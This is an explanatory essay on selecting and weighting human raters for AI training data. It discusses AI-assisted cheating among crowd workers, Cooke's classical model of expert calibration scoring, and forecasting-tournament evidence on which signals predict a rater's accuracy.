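AI models often do best on questions with checkable answers. If a chatbot gets 95% of such questions right, an applicant who copies its answers will pass a test requiring seven correct answers out of ten 99.9% of the time, more often than an honest applicant who gets 80% right. If the applicant keeps copying once hired, the developer will be paying for the chatbot's judgement instead of a human's.

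The best direct evidence suggests that AI-assisted submissions are uncommon on a good platform. In *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated*, Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) matched the ChatGPT histories of 408 weekly users to their 712,930 submissions on Prolific between December 2022 and February 2026. The users had help from ChatGPT with 1% of submissions, with no detectable increase over time. About 68% of the users had done this at least once, but 5% of them accounted for 64% of the cases. Sehgal and colleagues also cite research estimating that fully automated respondents make up no more than 1% of respondents on most platforms. Their own figure may be too low, because they could not see the use of other AI services, which about three-quarters of the people who shared their histories also used.

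Much higher figures usually count people instead of submissions, or come from other platforms. *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (2026) cites a finding that 34% of Prolific participants said they used language models for open-ended questions. In *A Penny for Your Prompts*, Xu and Malkin (2026) ran the same short survey on two platforms in mid-2025 and looked for signs of AI use, such as repeated copying and pasting. They suspected 8% of participants on Prolific and 83.7% on Mechanical Turk, although both groups had approval ratings above 98%.

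Xu and Malkin's survey included a multiple-choice comprehension question that three leading chatbots all answered correctly. Yet only 67.4% of suspected AI users got it right, compared with 90.9% of the others. The suspected AI users may have used AI for the written answers and clicked through the rest. Known-answer questions can still catch such people, but this may not last, since about half the assisted submissions in Sehgal and colleagues' data involved help with choices, ratings or exact answers.

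In *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, Cox (2026) reports that two contractors working on OpenAI's models said colleagues had lost their jobs for using AI. According to an internal document, reviewers should judge the overall pattern of someone's work and not use AI-detection software, because it is unreliable. Another contractor, who had worked for several AI companies, admitted to choosing responses at random or deliberately picking the worst. AI-detection software would miss this, but hidden questions with known answers should reveal it quickly.

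Simple measures to stop raters from using AI have had mixed results. When Xu and Malkin asked people on Prolific not to use AI, the number of suspected users fell from four in 50 to none, which could be chance. When they disabled copying and pasting on Mechanical Turk, they still suspected at least 27.5% of participants of using AI, and 29.4% gave useless answers. Keystroke records can help detect pasted text, but they are little help in detecting a rater who reads a chatbot's answer and clicks A or B.

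A supervised entry test is harder to cheat on, but the person who passes may not be the one who does the work. AlgorithmWatch's *Scams and Shadow Workers* reports that people sell and share verified accounts. Sehgal and colleagues recommend tracking each person across many projects, because cheating is concentrated among a few people. Without the heaviest 5% of users, the share of assisted submissions in their data would have been 0.4%. Those users currently have little to deter them, since researchers paid for 99.6% of the assisted submissions, including all 60 with a payment decision where the instructions were known to forbid AI.

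A developer can also test its known-answer questions on popular chatbots and keep some that the chatbots get wrong and whose correct answers experts have confirmed. Applicants who copy from a chatbot will tend to fail these questions, and those who pass have shown that they can catch a mistake chatbots make. The developer would have to repeat the test with each new generation of models, and suitable questions will become harder to find.

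## Scoring experts on their stated uncertainty: Cooke's classical model

A pass mark shows how often people are right, but not whether they know when they might be wrong. Risk analysts care about both, because they consult experts about quantities that nobody can measure in time, such as how far melting ice sheets will raise the sea. Many use structured expert elicitation, a family of fixed procedures for collecting and combining experts' estimates that let others check how the analyst reached the result. In the late 1980s, Roger Cooke, a mathematician at Delft University of Technology, developed a widely used version called the classical model. Analysts have since applied it to nuclear safety, food-borne disease and the volcanic eruption on the Caribbean island of Montserrat.

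The classical model is a form of performance weighting, which gives people more influence the better they did on questions with known answers. Unusually, it weights experts by how well they judge their own uncertainty, and gives no direct credit for a best guess that is close to the truth.

### From three numbers to a weight

Experts first answer questions from their own field, usually about ten, to which the study team already knows the answers. *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2020) gives an example from a study of food-borne illness in the United States, in which experts estimated how many of 11,277 samples of raw ground beef tested in 2016 contained Salmonella.

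An expert answers each question with three values. In the expert's judgment, the true number should have a 5% chance of being below the first value, a 50% chance of being below the second and a 95% chance of being below the third. If an expert answers 50, 150 and 600 and the true number is 200, the truth falls in the third of the four ranges that these values create. Over many questions, the truth should fall in the lowest range 5% of the time, in each of the two middle ranges 45% of the time and in the highest range 5% of the time.

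The calibration score compares those proportions, p = (0.05, 0.45, 0.45, 0.05), with the proportions s that the expert achieved on N questions. The gap between them is

I(s; p) = Σ sᵢ ln(sᵢ / pᵢ)

and the score is the probability that a chi-square variable with 3 degrees of freedom exceeds 2N·I(s; p). This is roughly the chance that a perfectly calibrated expert would do at least as badly by luck.

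For example, two experts each answer 20 questions. For the first, the truth falls in the four ranges 1, 9, 9 and 1 times, which matches the expected proportions exactly, so the gap is 0 and the score is 1. For the second, the counts are 4, 6, 6 and 4, so the gap is 0.311, 2N·I is 12.4 and the score is about 0.006. The second expert is overconfident, because the truth fell between the outer values only 60% of the time when it should have done so 90% of the time.

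An expert could be well calibrated and still useless, by giving enormous ranges. The model therefore also scores informativeness, which is higher when the ranges are narrow:

informativeness = Σ pᵢ ln(pᵢ / rᵢ), averaged over the questions

Here rᵢ is the width of the expert's i-th range as a share of the whole scale. The scale runs from the lowest to the highest value among the experts' answers and the true value, plus a margin, usually 10% at each end. On a scale from 0 to 100, an expert who says 30, 50 and 70 scores 0.55. An expert who says 40, 50 and 60, which halves the distance between the outer values, scores 1.15, about twice as much.

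An expert's weight is the product of their calibration and informativeness scores, or zero if calibration is below a cut-off. Calibration affects the weight more because it varies far more. An expert with a calibration of 1 and an informativeness of 0.55 gets 80 times the weight of one with 0.006 and 1.15. According to *Classical Model Performance Measures and Combination*, a supplement to Cooke and colleagues' paper, analysts normally choose the cut-off that maximizes the product of the weighted group's calibration and informativeness on the known-answer questions. This often leaves only one or two experts with any weight.

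On the target questions, the analyst takes a weighted average of the experts' probability distributions. Averaging their three values directly would be simpler, but it can produce a range that every expert considers very unlikely. If one expert is 90% sure that the answer lies between 0 and 1, and another is 90% sure that it lies between 10 and 11, averaging their values with equal weights gives a range of 5 to 6. Averaging the distributions keeps probability on both of the original ranges.

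### The record in 49 studies

Cooke and colleagues analysed 49 studies from 2006 onwards, in which 530 experts answered 580 questions with known answers, on subjects from volcanoes to food prices after Brexit. Most were badly calibrated. Only 140 scored at least 0.05 for calibration, a score that roughly 95% of perfectly calibrated experts would reach.

For an out-of-sample comparison, the researchers set the weights using 80% of the questions in a study, scored the weighted group on the other 20%, and repeated this for every possible split. Performance weighting had a higher product of calibration and informativeness than equal weighting in 42 of the 49 studies.

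Performance weighting did better only because it was more informative, meaning that it gave narrower ranges. Its calibration was slightly worse, with an average score of 0.43 on the held-out questions compared with 0.54 for equal weighting. Neither score is bad, since a perfectly calibrated expert would average 0.5. The advantage was larger in studies with an outstanding expert. Where the best expert's calibration score was above 0.5, performance weighting scored about 2.1 times as high as equal weighting on the combined measure, compared with 1.2 times in the other studies.

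These tests are noisy. When a study has ten questions, each test set has two, and moving one answer from a middle range to an outer one can cut the calibration score from 0.94 to 0.19. The weights also change from split to split. In a 2018 study of ice sheets, seven of the 20 experts had all the weight in some splits and none in others. Cooke and colleagues accept that the results support the method in general but not the weights in any particular study.

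They also used a test that does not require splitting the questions. For each question, a computer shuffled the answers among the experts in a panel, creating imaginary experts whose answers could come from a different real expert on each question. If the real experts differed only by luck, shuffling would not systematically change the scores. If some were consistently good, shuffling would mix their answers with worse ones, and few imaginary experts would score well.

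The researchers shuffled each panel 1,000 times. The real panel's average calibration score beat 95% of the shuffled panels in 20 of the 49 studies, when luck alone would have produced two or three such studies. Differences in skill therefore usually persist from one question to the next, although Cooke and colleagues estimate that luck could explain the differences in about a fifth of the studies. The test cannot show whether the skill carries over to target questions of a different kind.

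The experts also shared many errors. Nane and Cooke (2024), in *Scoring rules and performance, new analysis of expert judgment data*, looked at where the truth fell within each expert's distribution in the ice-sheet study. Differences between questions explained 55% of the variation, and differences between experts explained less than 2%. The second figure understates how much the experts differed, because an overconfident expert who errs in both directions looks average on this measure. On two questions, the truth fell on average at about the 94th percentile of the experts' distributions. Nearly everyone had guessed too low on those questions, so reweighting the panel could do little to correct the error.

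### Best guesses and whole distributions

Cooke and colleagues found that asking experts about their uncertainty improves even a single-number estimate, though many organisers who want only that number see no reason to ask. The usual method, averaging the experts' middle values, had a typical error 1.46 times that of the median of an equally weighted combined distribution, and 1.65 times that of the median of a performance-weighted one. For the Salmonella question, the average of the middle values was 533, while both combined distributions had medians close to the true figure of 200.

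Combining distributions with equal weights cut the typical error by about 32%, and performance weighting cut the remaining error by about 12%. The 12% is probably an overestimate, because the researchers set the weights using the same questions they used to measure the error. An organiser with no known-answer questions can therefore get most of the benefit by asking experts for ranges and weighting them equally.

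Cooke (2026), in *Wisdom/Madness of Crowds and Perils of Point Forecasts*, explains that averaging experts' best guesses can go badly wrong because their errors are fat-tailed, meaning that extreme errors are common enough to dominate the average. If nine experts say 200 and one says 20,000, the average is 2,180. Adding experts can make the average worse, since each new expert may be the one who is wildly wrong. But Cooke finds that larger and more diverse panels help when experts give probability distributions.

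This limits the wisdom of crowds, but mostly for open-ended quantities. A rater who scores a response out of ten, or gives the probability that it is the better one, cannot be wrong by a factor of 100. The limit would matter if a developer asked raters how many people a piece of dangerous advice might harm.

### Criticisms of the method

Clemen (2008), in *Comment on Cooke's classical method*, asked whether the weights encourage experts to report their beliefs honestly on each question and whether the method works out of sample. Critics still discuss both questions.

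The worry about honesty is justified in principle. Cooke's theory shows that experts maximize their expected score in the long run by being honest about a whole set of questions, but the calibration score depends only on how many true answers fall in each range. Suppose an expert knows nothing about 20 questions except that every answer lies between 1 and 1,000. On nine of them the expert says 0, 1 and 1,000, which puts the truth in the third range. On nine more the expert says 0, 1,000 and 1,001, which puts it in the second. On the last two, the expert gives three values above 1,000 for one and three values below 1 for the other, which puts one answer in the first range and one in the fourth. The counts of 1, 9, 9 and 1 earn a perfect score of 1, whereas an honest and perfectly calibrated expert would average 0.5. An analyst who interviews ten scientists would notice this, but a developer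 that pays thousands of anonymous raters by their calibration scores might miss a subtler version.

On the second question, Clemen removed one known-answer question at a time, predicted it from the others and found that performance weighting won in only nine of 14 studies. Cooke (2008), in *Response to discussants*, objected that this procedure is biased. Removing a question lowers the weight of the experts who did well on it, so the weights are always tilted against the people best able to answer the missing question. Cooke instead split the questions in 13 larger studies into halves and used each half to predict the other. Performance weighting won 20 of the 26 comparisons. If the two methods were equally good, the chance of at least 20 wins would be about 0.5%. (Cooke gives 0.12%, which is the chance of at least 21.)

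Both sides judged success by the model's own measures. *Continuous Distributions and Measures of Statistical Accuracy for Structured Expert Judgment* (Rongen, Nane and colleagues, 2025) therefore weighted experts by Cooke's calibration score but judged the results by four other measures of calibration. Performance weighting scored higher on three of them, averaging 0.51 to 0.52 against 0.38 to 0.39 for equal weighting. Equal weighting scored higher on the fourth, 0.69 against 0.63, but that measure gives better scores to ranges that are too wide and doesn't detect when an expert always guesses too high.

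The same study casts doubt on choosing the cut-off that gives the best score. Doing so raised average calibration on Cooke's measure from 0.40 to 0.55. It lowered calibration on all the other measures, slightly on three and from 0.63 to 0.50 on the one that rewards wide ranges. This suggests that the cut-off was partly fitted to quirks of Cooke's measure. All these comparisons were in-sample, and Cooke co-wrote the paper.

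A small independent comparison was less favourable to the model. Williams, Wilson and Wilson (2020), in *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF*, asked three specialists in motor neurone disease ten known-answer questions. The classical model weighted the specialists on each question by their performance on the other nine. The specialists then discussed the questions and agreed on joint answers using the Sheffield Elicitation Framework. The classical model had the smallest squared error for its middle values, 14.7 against 26.6 for equal weighting and 18.8 for discussion. On two scores for the whole distribution, discussion did best and the classical model was about level with equal weighting. Discussion had an advantage because the specialists were answering for the second time and could see the earlier answers.

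Williams and colleagues' study also shows how much the choice of questions can affect an expert's weight. One specialist got no weight, mainly because of four questions that asked for a number of people per 100,000 instead of a percentage. Without those questions, that specialist would have had the largest weight of the three, 0.45. The specialist may have known the subject but had trouble with the units.

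Such reversals are likely when there are few questions. Cooke reports that removing one of ten questions often changes the weighted group's calibration score by a factor of two or three. The model also penalises the same fault less severely when there are fewer questions. The overconfident expert whose counts were 4, 6, 6 and 4 scored 0.006 on twenty questions, but counts of 2, 3, 3 and 2 on ten questions would score 0.10. The chi-square formula is also an approximation, which Nane and Cooke describe as good enough to detect large differences between experts when there are about ten questions. Williams and colleagues cite a much less optimistic estimate by Bolger and Rowe that detecting a difference of 0.1 in calibration would take 1,546 judgements.

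### Questions that share a cause

The formula also assumes that the known-answer questions are independent. *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model* (Calleo, 2026) shows that well-calibrated experts can score poorly when they are not. For example, one study of political violence asked for the number of terrorist attacks in 2016 in each of eight regions. If attacks rose unexpectedly around the world that year, an expert could miss all eight answers because of that one surprise, and the classical model would count eight separate failures. In Calleo's simulations, up to 68% of perfectly calibrated experts scored below 0.05, when only about 5% should have.

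Calleo addresses this by estimating how many independent questions would carry as much information as the full set. In three studies with related questions, 18 to 21 questions carried about as much information as 11 to 13 independent ones, although the estimates depend on how the analyst models the relationships. The simplest correction replaces N in the formula with the smaller number. If the 20 questions in the earlier example were equivalent to only 11 independent ones, the overconfident expert's score would rise from 0.006 to about 0.08.

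The correction makes the score a fairer description of an expert, but in simulations the corrected weights did about as well as the original ones on new questions, or slightly worse. The original score is too low for everyone, but it is still lowest for the worst experts, so they tend to lose influence. Choosing the best-scoring cut-off mattered more. Without any cut-off, performance weighting had an error 14% to 19% lower than equal weighting. With the best-scoring cut-off, the reduction was at most 6% and sometimes zero. Together with Rongen and colleagues' results, this is a good reason to give every expert some weight rather than rely on one or two.

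Calleo also points out a weakness in the out-of-sample evidence. If related questions are split between the training and test sets, the same surprise affects both, and experts who happened to anticipate it look skilful in both. Keeping related questions in the same set would be a stricter test. A developer should likewise keep known-answer comparisons in the same set if they come from one document or test for one kind of error.

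### An adaptation for preference labels

RLHF raters compare responses rather than estimate quantities, so a developer cannot use Cooke's procedure unchanged. The developer could instead ask raters for the probability that response A is better, and include some comparisons whose answers it has checked. Asking for probabilities directly has a precedent in *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (Dong, Liao and colleagues, 2022), which recommends giving industry experts fixed ranges and asking how likely each is, because people find this easier than supplying the 5th, 50th and 95th percentiles.

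The 49 studies do not test this adaptation, since their experts estimated quantities. Zheng and Zhang (2026) tested a related method in *Uncertainty-Aware Trust Estimation for Multi-LLM Systems via Structured Expert Judgement*, but they used a different score and had language models, not human raters, answer multiple-choice questions. On one benchmark, weighting raised accuracy from 92.1% to 94.3% in a mixed panel of seven models but made almost no difference in a panel of three similar ones.

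To apply the adaptation, the developer first converts each answer into confidence in the response the rater favours, so a 10% chance that A is better becomes 90% confidence in B. For each confidence level c, the developer counts the n checked comparisons on which the rater used it and the share s that the rater got right. The gap at that level is

I(s; c) = s ln(s / c) + (1 − s) ln((1 − s) / (1 − c))

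The developer adds up 2n·I(s; c) across the levels and compares the total with a chi-square distribution that has one degree of freedom per level. Informativeness is the average of I(c; 0.5), which measures how far the stated probabilities are from 50%, so a rater who always says 50% gets no weight.

Suppose three raters each judge 40 checked comparisons and can state a confidence of 60% or 90%.

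| | Dee | Eli | Fay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right when 90% confident | 18 of 20 | 14 of 20 | never 90% confident |
| Right when 60% confident | 12 of 20 | 12 of 20 | 36 of 40 |
| Right overall | 75% | 65% | 90% |
| Calibration score | 1 | 0.05 | 0.00002 |
| Informativeness | 0.19 | 0.19 | 0.02 |
| Weight before rescaling | 0.19 | 0.009 | almost 0 |
| Brier score (lower is better) | 0.165 | 0.245 | 0.180 |

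The method rightly ranks Dee above Eli, who is overconfident. But it also gives Fay almost no weight for being underconfident, even though Fay picks the better response most often. The Brier score gives Fay a much more sensible rating.

Nane and Cooke use a similar contrast to argue against scores like Brier's. They imagine two forecasters who each give 1,000 probabilities of rain, spread evenly from 5% to 95%. The first is perfectly calibrated. For the second, it rains on 1% of the days with a forecast below 50% and on 99% of the days with a forecast above 50%. The second forecaster gets a much better Brier score, 0.09 against 0.17, even though their probabilities are badly wrong. Nane and Cooke conclude that such scores are generally unsuitable for evaluating experts.

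For preference labels, however, the second forecaster's approach would be better. If a developer records only which response is better, it would give the right label 99% of the time, and the first forecaster's only 75%. The developer could also correct the second forecaster's probabilities by replacing each stated figure with how often it turned out to be right. The same correction would change Fay's 60% to 90%.

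Weighting raters by calibration therefore makes most sense when the developer will use their probabilities as stated. For example, if a rater gives B a 60% chance of being preferred to A, the developer could train a reward model to predict that probability instead of treating B as the certain winner. For ordinary A-or-B labels, accuracy on the checked comparisons is a better basis for weights.

A developer that does want calibrated raters will need many checked comparisons. Five confidence levels with 20 comparisons at each would take 100 per rater, and more if the rater rarely uses some levels. They must also include close calls, because a set of obvious comparisons would make a rater who is properly cautious about hard questions look like Fay.

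## Forecasting tournaments: the three signals compared on the same people

The evidence so far comes from different people doing different tasks. Agreement predicted accuracy far better among dermatologists than reputation did in Burgman's workshops, but some of that gap may be due to the tasks rather than the signals. Forecasting tournaments allow a fairer comparison, because all three signals come from the same people. Entrants report their education and take tests before they start. The organiser can compare their forecasts with the crowd's straight away, and later finds out who was right.

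### How the Good Judgment Project found superforecasters

The best-known tournament began in 2011, when the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for US intelligence agencies, gave several research teams the same questions about world events. The Good Judgment Project, led by Tetlock and the psychologist Barbara Mellers, won. It recruited thousands of volunteers and asked them more than 100 questions each season, which lasted about nine months. Forecasters gave probabilities, could change them at any time until a question closed, and saw their Brier scores on a leaderboard.

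After each season, the project invited the top 2% of forecasters to work as "superforecasters" in the next one. According to Atanasov and Himmelstein, it chose them by final rank alone, without considering their degrees, jobs or test results.

Forecasters' ranks were moderately stable from one season to the next, with a correlation of 0.37 between the second and third seasons and 0.44 between the third and fourth. In the project's prediction markets, where the project ranked people by their earnings from trading on the outcomes, the correlations were only 0.25 and 0.18, because earnings are a noisier measure of skill.

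The average member of the top 2% finishes a season about 2.42 standard deviations above the mean. With a correlation of about 0.4, the formula for the gain from selection gives a rough estimate that this person should finish the next season about one standard deviation above the mean, around the 84th percentile. More than half the lead should disappear, either because luck produced it or because the person's skill or effort changed.

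Superforecasters stayed ahead of other forecasters for three years in a row, but selection may not fully explain this, because the project also put them in elite teams. It had already trained some ordinary forecasters in probability and placed some in teams. These differences cannot explain who became a superforecaster, since the project took the top 2% within each experimental group, but they could partly explain how well superforecasters did afterwards.

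The benefits of training and teamwork are less certain than they used to be. Atanasov and Himmelstein cite a later tournament in which people who took an optional training module were 0.42 standard deviations more accurate than those who did not. The researchers attributed most of this gap to the training and the rest to better forecasters choosing to take it. But Schuler, Murmann and colleagues reanalysed the Good Judgment Project's data on 9,694 forecasters in *Individual foresight* (2025) and found that training and teamwork may not have improved foresight as they define it. The ordinary Brier score can reward people for waiting until a question becomes easier, so they prefer a score that penalises errors more heavily as a question nears its end, when errors are less excusable.

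Superforecasters still did well on the new score. Schuler and colleagues count this in the score's favour, which is slightly circular because it assumes that the project picked the right people. Even so, the case for selection seems to depend less on the scoring rule than the case for training does.

### Seven signals in one pool

The clearest evidence on selection comes from forecasters who worked alone. Atanasov and Himmelstein studied 515 of them from the Good Judgment Project, each of whom had made at least two forecasts on at least ten questions. They randomly split each person's questions into two halves, averaging about 21 questions each. They measured signals such as past accuracy on one half and correlated them with the person's accuracy on the other. They scored accuracy as a Brier score relative to other people's scores on the same question, so nobody was penalized for choosing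 hard questions.

In the table, a positive correlation means that the signal is associated with better accuracy. The last two columns assume that signal and accuracy are jointly normal. The gain, in standard deviations of measured accuracy, is 1.755 × r, and the chance of picking the more accurate of two people is ½ + arcsin(r)/π.

| Signal | Type | Correlation with accuracy | Gain from keeping the top 10% | Chance of picking the better of two people |
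|---|---|---|---|---|
| Past accuracy | Known-answer performance | 0.74 | 1.30 | 77% |
| Closeness to the crowd's consensus (proxy score) | Agreement | 0.60 | 1.05 | 70% |
| Small changes when updating a forecast | Behaviour | 0.45 | 0.79 | 65% |
| Reasoning tests | Proxy trait | 0.27 | 0.47 | 59% |
| Political knowledge quiz | Known answers, but about facts | 0.10 | 0.18 | 53% |
| Advanced degree | Proxy trait | −0.01 | −0.02 | 50% |
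| Self-rated expertise | Proxy trait | 0.00 | 0.00 | 50% |

Past accuracy was the best signal, but proxy scores achieved about four-fifths of the gain without using any answers. Even proxy scores based only on each person's first forecast had a correlation of 0.52, and an organiser can calculate these scores within days of asking a question.

Past forecasts and a politics quiz can both be scored against known answers, but past forecasts had a correlation of 0.74 with forecasting accuracy and the quiz only 0.10. People who did well on the quiz in one season tended to do well in others, so it was not especially unreliable. It measured political knowledge, which had little to do with how well people forecast political events. A developer could make the same mistake by testing raters on medical facts when their job is to compare medical explanations.

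Self-rated expertise is a more extreme case. People's ratings of their own expertise on one half of the questions correlated at 0.97 with their ratings on the other half, so some people consistently thought of themselves as experts, but they were no more accurate than anyone else.

The reasoning score combined four tests, two of which require a fee. The two free tests, a short numeracy test and the Cognitive Reflection Test, did just as well on their own, with a correlation of 0.28. Questions on the Cognitive Reflection Test have an obvious but wrong answer.

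Tetlock found that foxes were more accurate than hedgehogs, but this did not hold up in the Good Judgment Project, where scores on a fox-hedgehog questionnaire had a correlation of only 0.08 with accuracy, which was not statistically significant. The questionnaire was unreliable, however, and the difference may still exist among experts. Atanasov and Himmelstein also suspect that once a trait becomes famous, people learn which answers make them look good.

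### Judging once and judging repeatedly

Tournament scores depend on persistence as well as judgement, because forecasters can keep revising their forecasts. Someone who checks the news every morning and updates will beat an equally shrewd person who forecasts only once. Raters usually label an item once and don't revise it, so the accuracy of a person's first forecast is more relevant to rating.

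The accuracy of people's first forecasts was nearly as consistent as their overall accuracy, with a correlation of 0.68 between halves, but different signals predicted it. People who updated more often had better overall accuracy (a correlation of 0.32), but their first forecasts were hardly better than other people's (0.09). Political knowledge did not predict first-forecast accuracy (0.01), while reasoning tests predicted it slightly better than they predicted overall accuracy (0.29). The proxy score for first forecasts was still predictive, with a correlation of 0.53.

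Atanasov and Himmelstein also split the Brier score into parts. Calibration on one half of the questions correlated at 0.36 with overall accuracy on the other half. Discrimination, the ability to give higher probabilities to events that happen than to those that don't, correlated at 0.57. Most of these forecasters were fairly well calibrated, so calibration did little to distinguish the best of them. This is another reason not to choose raters for A-or-B labels mainly by their calibration.

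The correlation of 0.74 for past accuracy is probably higher than a developer would see. The split was random, so both halves covered the same period, with the same surprises in the news and bursts of enthusiasm. A developer selects people now for work they will do later, which is more like predicting one season's accuracy from the previous season's. With a correlation of 0.4, keeping the top 10% would gain 0.70 standard deviations instead of 1.30. Proxy scores would probably predict less well too, since they come from the same forecasts. Scores on reasoning tests may be more stable, so the true advantage of a track record over a test could be smaller than it appears in the table.

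### What each signal adds to the others

Signals overlap, so a developer that already has one may gain little from another. Atanasov and Himmelstein tested this with LASSO regression, which predicts accuracy from all the signals at once but penalises every non-zero weight. A signal that adds too little to offset the penalty gets a weight of zero. They ran each model twice, swapping the two halves of the questions, and put all the signals on a common scale so the weights were comparable.

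The first analysis left out past accuracy, as if no question had resolved yet. The proxy score for first forecasts got by far the largest weight, 0.137 in one run and 0.098 in the other. The next largest weight (0.060 and 0.042) went to how far a person's first forecasts were from an even split between the possible answers; bolder forecasters did better. Frequent updating got about 0.03 in both runs, and the size of updates got 0.004 and 0.040. Reasoning tests got only 0.004 and 0.012. Political knowledge, open-mindedness, advanced degrees and self-rated expertise all got zero.

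Boldness alone was a weak signal, with a correlation of 0.15. It probably became more useful because proxy scores penalise people who know more than the crowd, and giving some credit for boldness partly offsets this.

The researchers then added past accuracy and proxy scores for the new questions they were trying to predict. Past accuracy and closeness to the consensus on the new questions stayed in, while reasoning tests and closeness to the consensus on the old questions dropped out. A developer can collect both past accuracy, which shows how good someone usually is, and agreement on the new questions, which adds information about how they are doing this time.

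The quality of proxy scores depends on the quality of the consensus behind them. The Good Judgment Project's consensus was usually good. Its forecasters regularly learned how accurate they had been, so they could correct shared mistakes, and the project did not score them on how closely they matched the crowd. Raters who never learn the answers, or whose pay depends on agreement, may produce a less reliable consensus.

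Atanasov and Himmelstein describe a smaller study in which 175 people forecast 11 events. Proxy scores on about half the events correlated at 0.44 with accuracy on the rest. The scores were slightly better at identifying poor forecasters than good ones, as the earlier evidence on similarity would suggest.

The 515 forecasters were also volunteers who had kept forecasting world politics long enough to qualify for the analysis. They probably varied less in education, knowledge and reasoning ability than the general public, which would make all three look less useful. A reasoning test could therefore be more useful than the table suggests to a developer that recruits from the general public.

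Most of the evidence concerns politics and economics, but some of the pattern also appears in *Forecasting Social Science* (DellaVigna and Vivalt, 2025), which examined forecasts of the results of 100 social science projects. Academics were slightly more accurate than other people, but expertise in the relevant field did not help. People who forecast one study well also tended to forecast others well. People who were more confident in their forecasts were less accurate, whereas in the Good Judgment Project bolder forecasts went with better accuracy. The two results are compatible because someone can give a probability of 95% without thinking of themselves as an especially good forecaster. The organiser should look at people's forecasts rather than ask them how good they are.

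### How quickly a track record overtakes traits

A new rater has no track record, so a developer has to start with other signals. In *Forecasting forecaster accuracy*, Himmelstein, Atanasov and Budescu (2021) used data from IARPA's next tournament, the Hybrid Forecasting Competition, to measure how long traits remain useful.

The first season, in 2018, had 188 questions and 326 volunteers who made at least five forecasts. They spent about 51 minutes before the season began on 106 test items that covered reasoning, thinking style and political knowledge. Their scores, together with age, gender and education, explained 14% of the variation in accuracy between forecasters.

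The researchers then calculated each person's track record after 10 questions had resolved, after 20, and so on up to 80. At each point, they used the track record and the traits to predict accuracy on the remaining 108 questions. After 20 questions, the track record already predicted accuracy better than the traits did. After 80, the full model explained 57% of the variation in accuracy between forecasters.

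Twenty questions had resolved by then, but most people had answered only a few of them. The average volunteer forecast 14 questions in the whole season. With so little evidence about accuracy, the number of forecasts a person had made was at first a better guide than their accuracy. Accuracy became the best predictor only after more than 40 questions had resolved. Early in a project, a developer may therefore learn more from raters' apparent effort than from their first few scores.

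The result also depended on how the researchers measured past accuracy. The 57% came from an item response model, which gives more weight to questions that separate good forecasters from bad ones and accounts for late forecasts being easier. With a simpler score that adjusted only for question difficulty, the figure was 34%.

The second season used 547 paid workers from Mechanical Turk and 398 questions. A shorter set of 36 test items, again with demographic information, explained 11% of the variation, so cutting two-thirds of the items lost little predictive power. Past performance again became a better predictor than traits after 20 questions. This time accuracy was the best predictor from the start, probably because the workers had to make at least five forecasts a week to be paid and so differed less in effort.

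Education was the most useful trait among the volunteers but did not help among the paid workers. The researchers think this is because only 11% of the workers had a bachelor's degree, which left little variation to learn from. Developers should not assume that a trait useful in one pool will be useful in another.

Himmelstein and colleagues also used their estimates of skill to weight the crowd's forecasts. In the first season, every set of weights beat equal weighting, but only by 0.09 to 0.16 standard deviations, and the sets differed even less from each other. As in Hasan's study of skin lesions, knowing who was skilled helped less once many people's answers were pooled.

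### Faster tests of forecasting skill

A track record takes months to build, so researchers have looked for tests that predict forecasting accuracy better than general reasoning tests do. *Measuring probabilistic coherence to identify superior forecasters* (Ho, Budescu and Himmelstein, 2025) introduces the Coherence Forecasting Scale, which checks whether people follow the rules of probability. Someone who gives a candidate a 70% chance of winning and a 40% chance of losing breaks one of these rules. So does someone who thinks a share price is more likely to rise above $110 than above $100.

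In three tournaments that rewarded accuracy, people who scored higher on the scale were more accurate, and the scale predicted accuracy better than any other trait the researchers measured. Atanasov and Himmelstein report a correlation with accuracy of 0.50 for the 18-item version, compared with 0.34 for a number-series completion test and 0.28 for numeracy.

The scale is convenient because its correct answers follow from logic, so nobody has to wait for events or pay an expert to write an answer key. But people can be coherent and wrong. Someone who gives an event a 90% chance of happening and a 10% chance of not happening is coherent, even if the event never happens. A similar test for preference labels would check whether a rater who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C, but a rater who always chose the longer response would pass.

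*The Forecasting Proficiency Test*, by Mark Himmelstein and colleagues, describes a one-hour test that combines cognitive tasks with real forecasting questions. The test explains 75% of the variance in forecasters' accuracy, and the top 20% of test-takers forecast about as accurately as superforecasters. Some specialised abilities predicted accuracy even after the researchers allowed for general intelligence. One was Bayesian reasoning, the ability to revise a probability by the right amount when new evidence arrives.

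If the 75% is a squared correlation, the test has a correlation of 0.87 with accuracy. That is higher than the 0.74 correlation between two halves of a forecaster's own record in the Good Judgment Project, which is a reason to check how the 75% was calculated.

Much of it probably comes from the forecasting questions. *Identifying good forecasters via adaptive cognitive tests* (Merkle, Petrov and colleagues, 2024) analysed 1,194 people from the same project and found that the cognitive tests alone had a correlation of 0.67 with accuracy, which explains 45% of the variance. The forecasting questions add a short track record, but an organiser can score them against the truth only once the outcomes are known. A developer that has to choose people on the day it tests them should expect to explain something closer to 45% of the variance.

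The figure also depends on which forecasts the test had to predict. In *Measuring Forecasting Proficiency*, Setti, Feuerstahler and colleagues describe a study in which participants completed seven surveys a week apart. The researchers planned in advance to use forecasts from the second, fourth and sixth surveys to predict accuracy in the first and seventh, which kept the two sets of forecasts separate. But the same people answered the same kind of question over a few weeks, so a sudden jump in prices could have helped or hurt the same people in both sets. In the Good Judgment Project, the correlation for past accuracy was much lower between seasons than between random halves, and the test's correlation might also fall over a longer gap.

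Finally, 75% could be a share of the variation in measured accuracy or in underlying skill. Measured accuracy includes luck, which no test can predict. With 21 questions in each half of the Good Judgment Project data, even perfect knowledge of every forecaster's skill would have explained only about 74% of the variation in their scores. A test could explain 75% of the variation in measured accuracy only if luck affected the scores less than it did there. Researchers can instead estimate the correlation with underlying skill by dividing the observed correlation by the square root of the outcome's reliability. If the reliability were 0.74, Merkle and colleagues' correlation of 0.67 would rise to 0.78, and the share explained would rise from 45% to 61% without any change in the test. Either figure can be correct, but a developer comparing two tests needs the same kind of figure for both.

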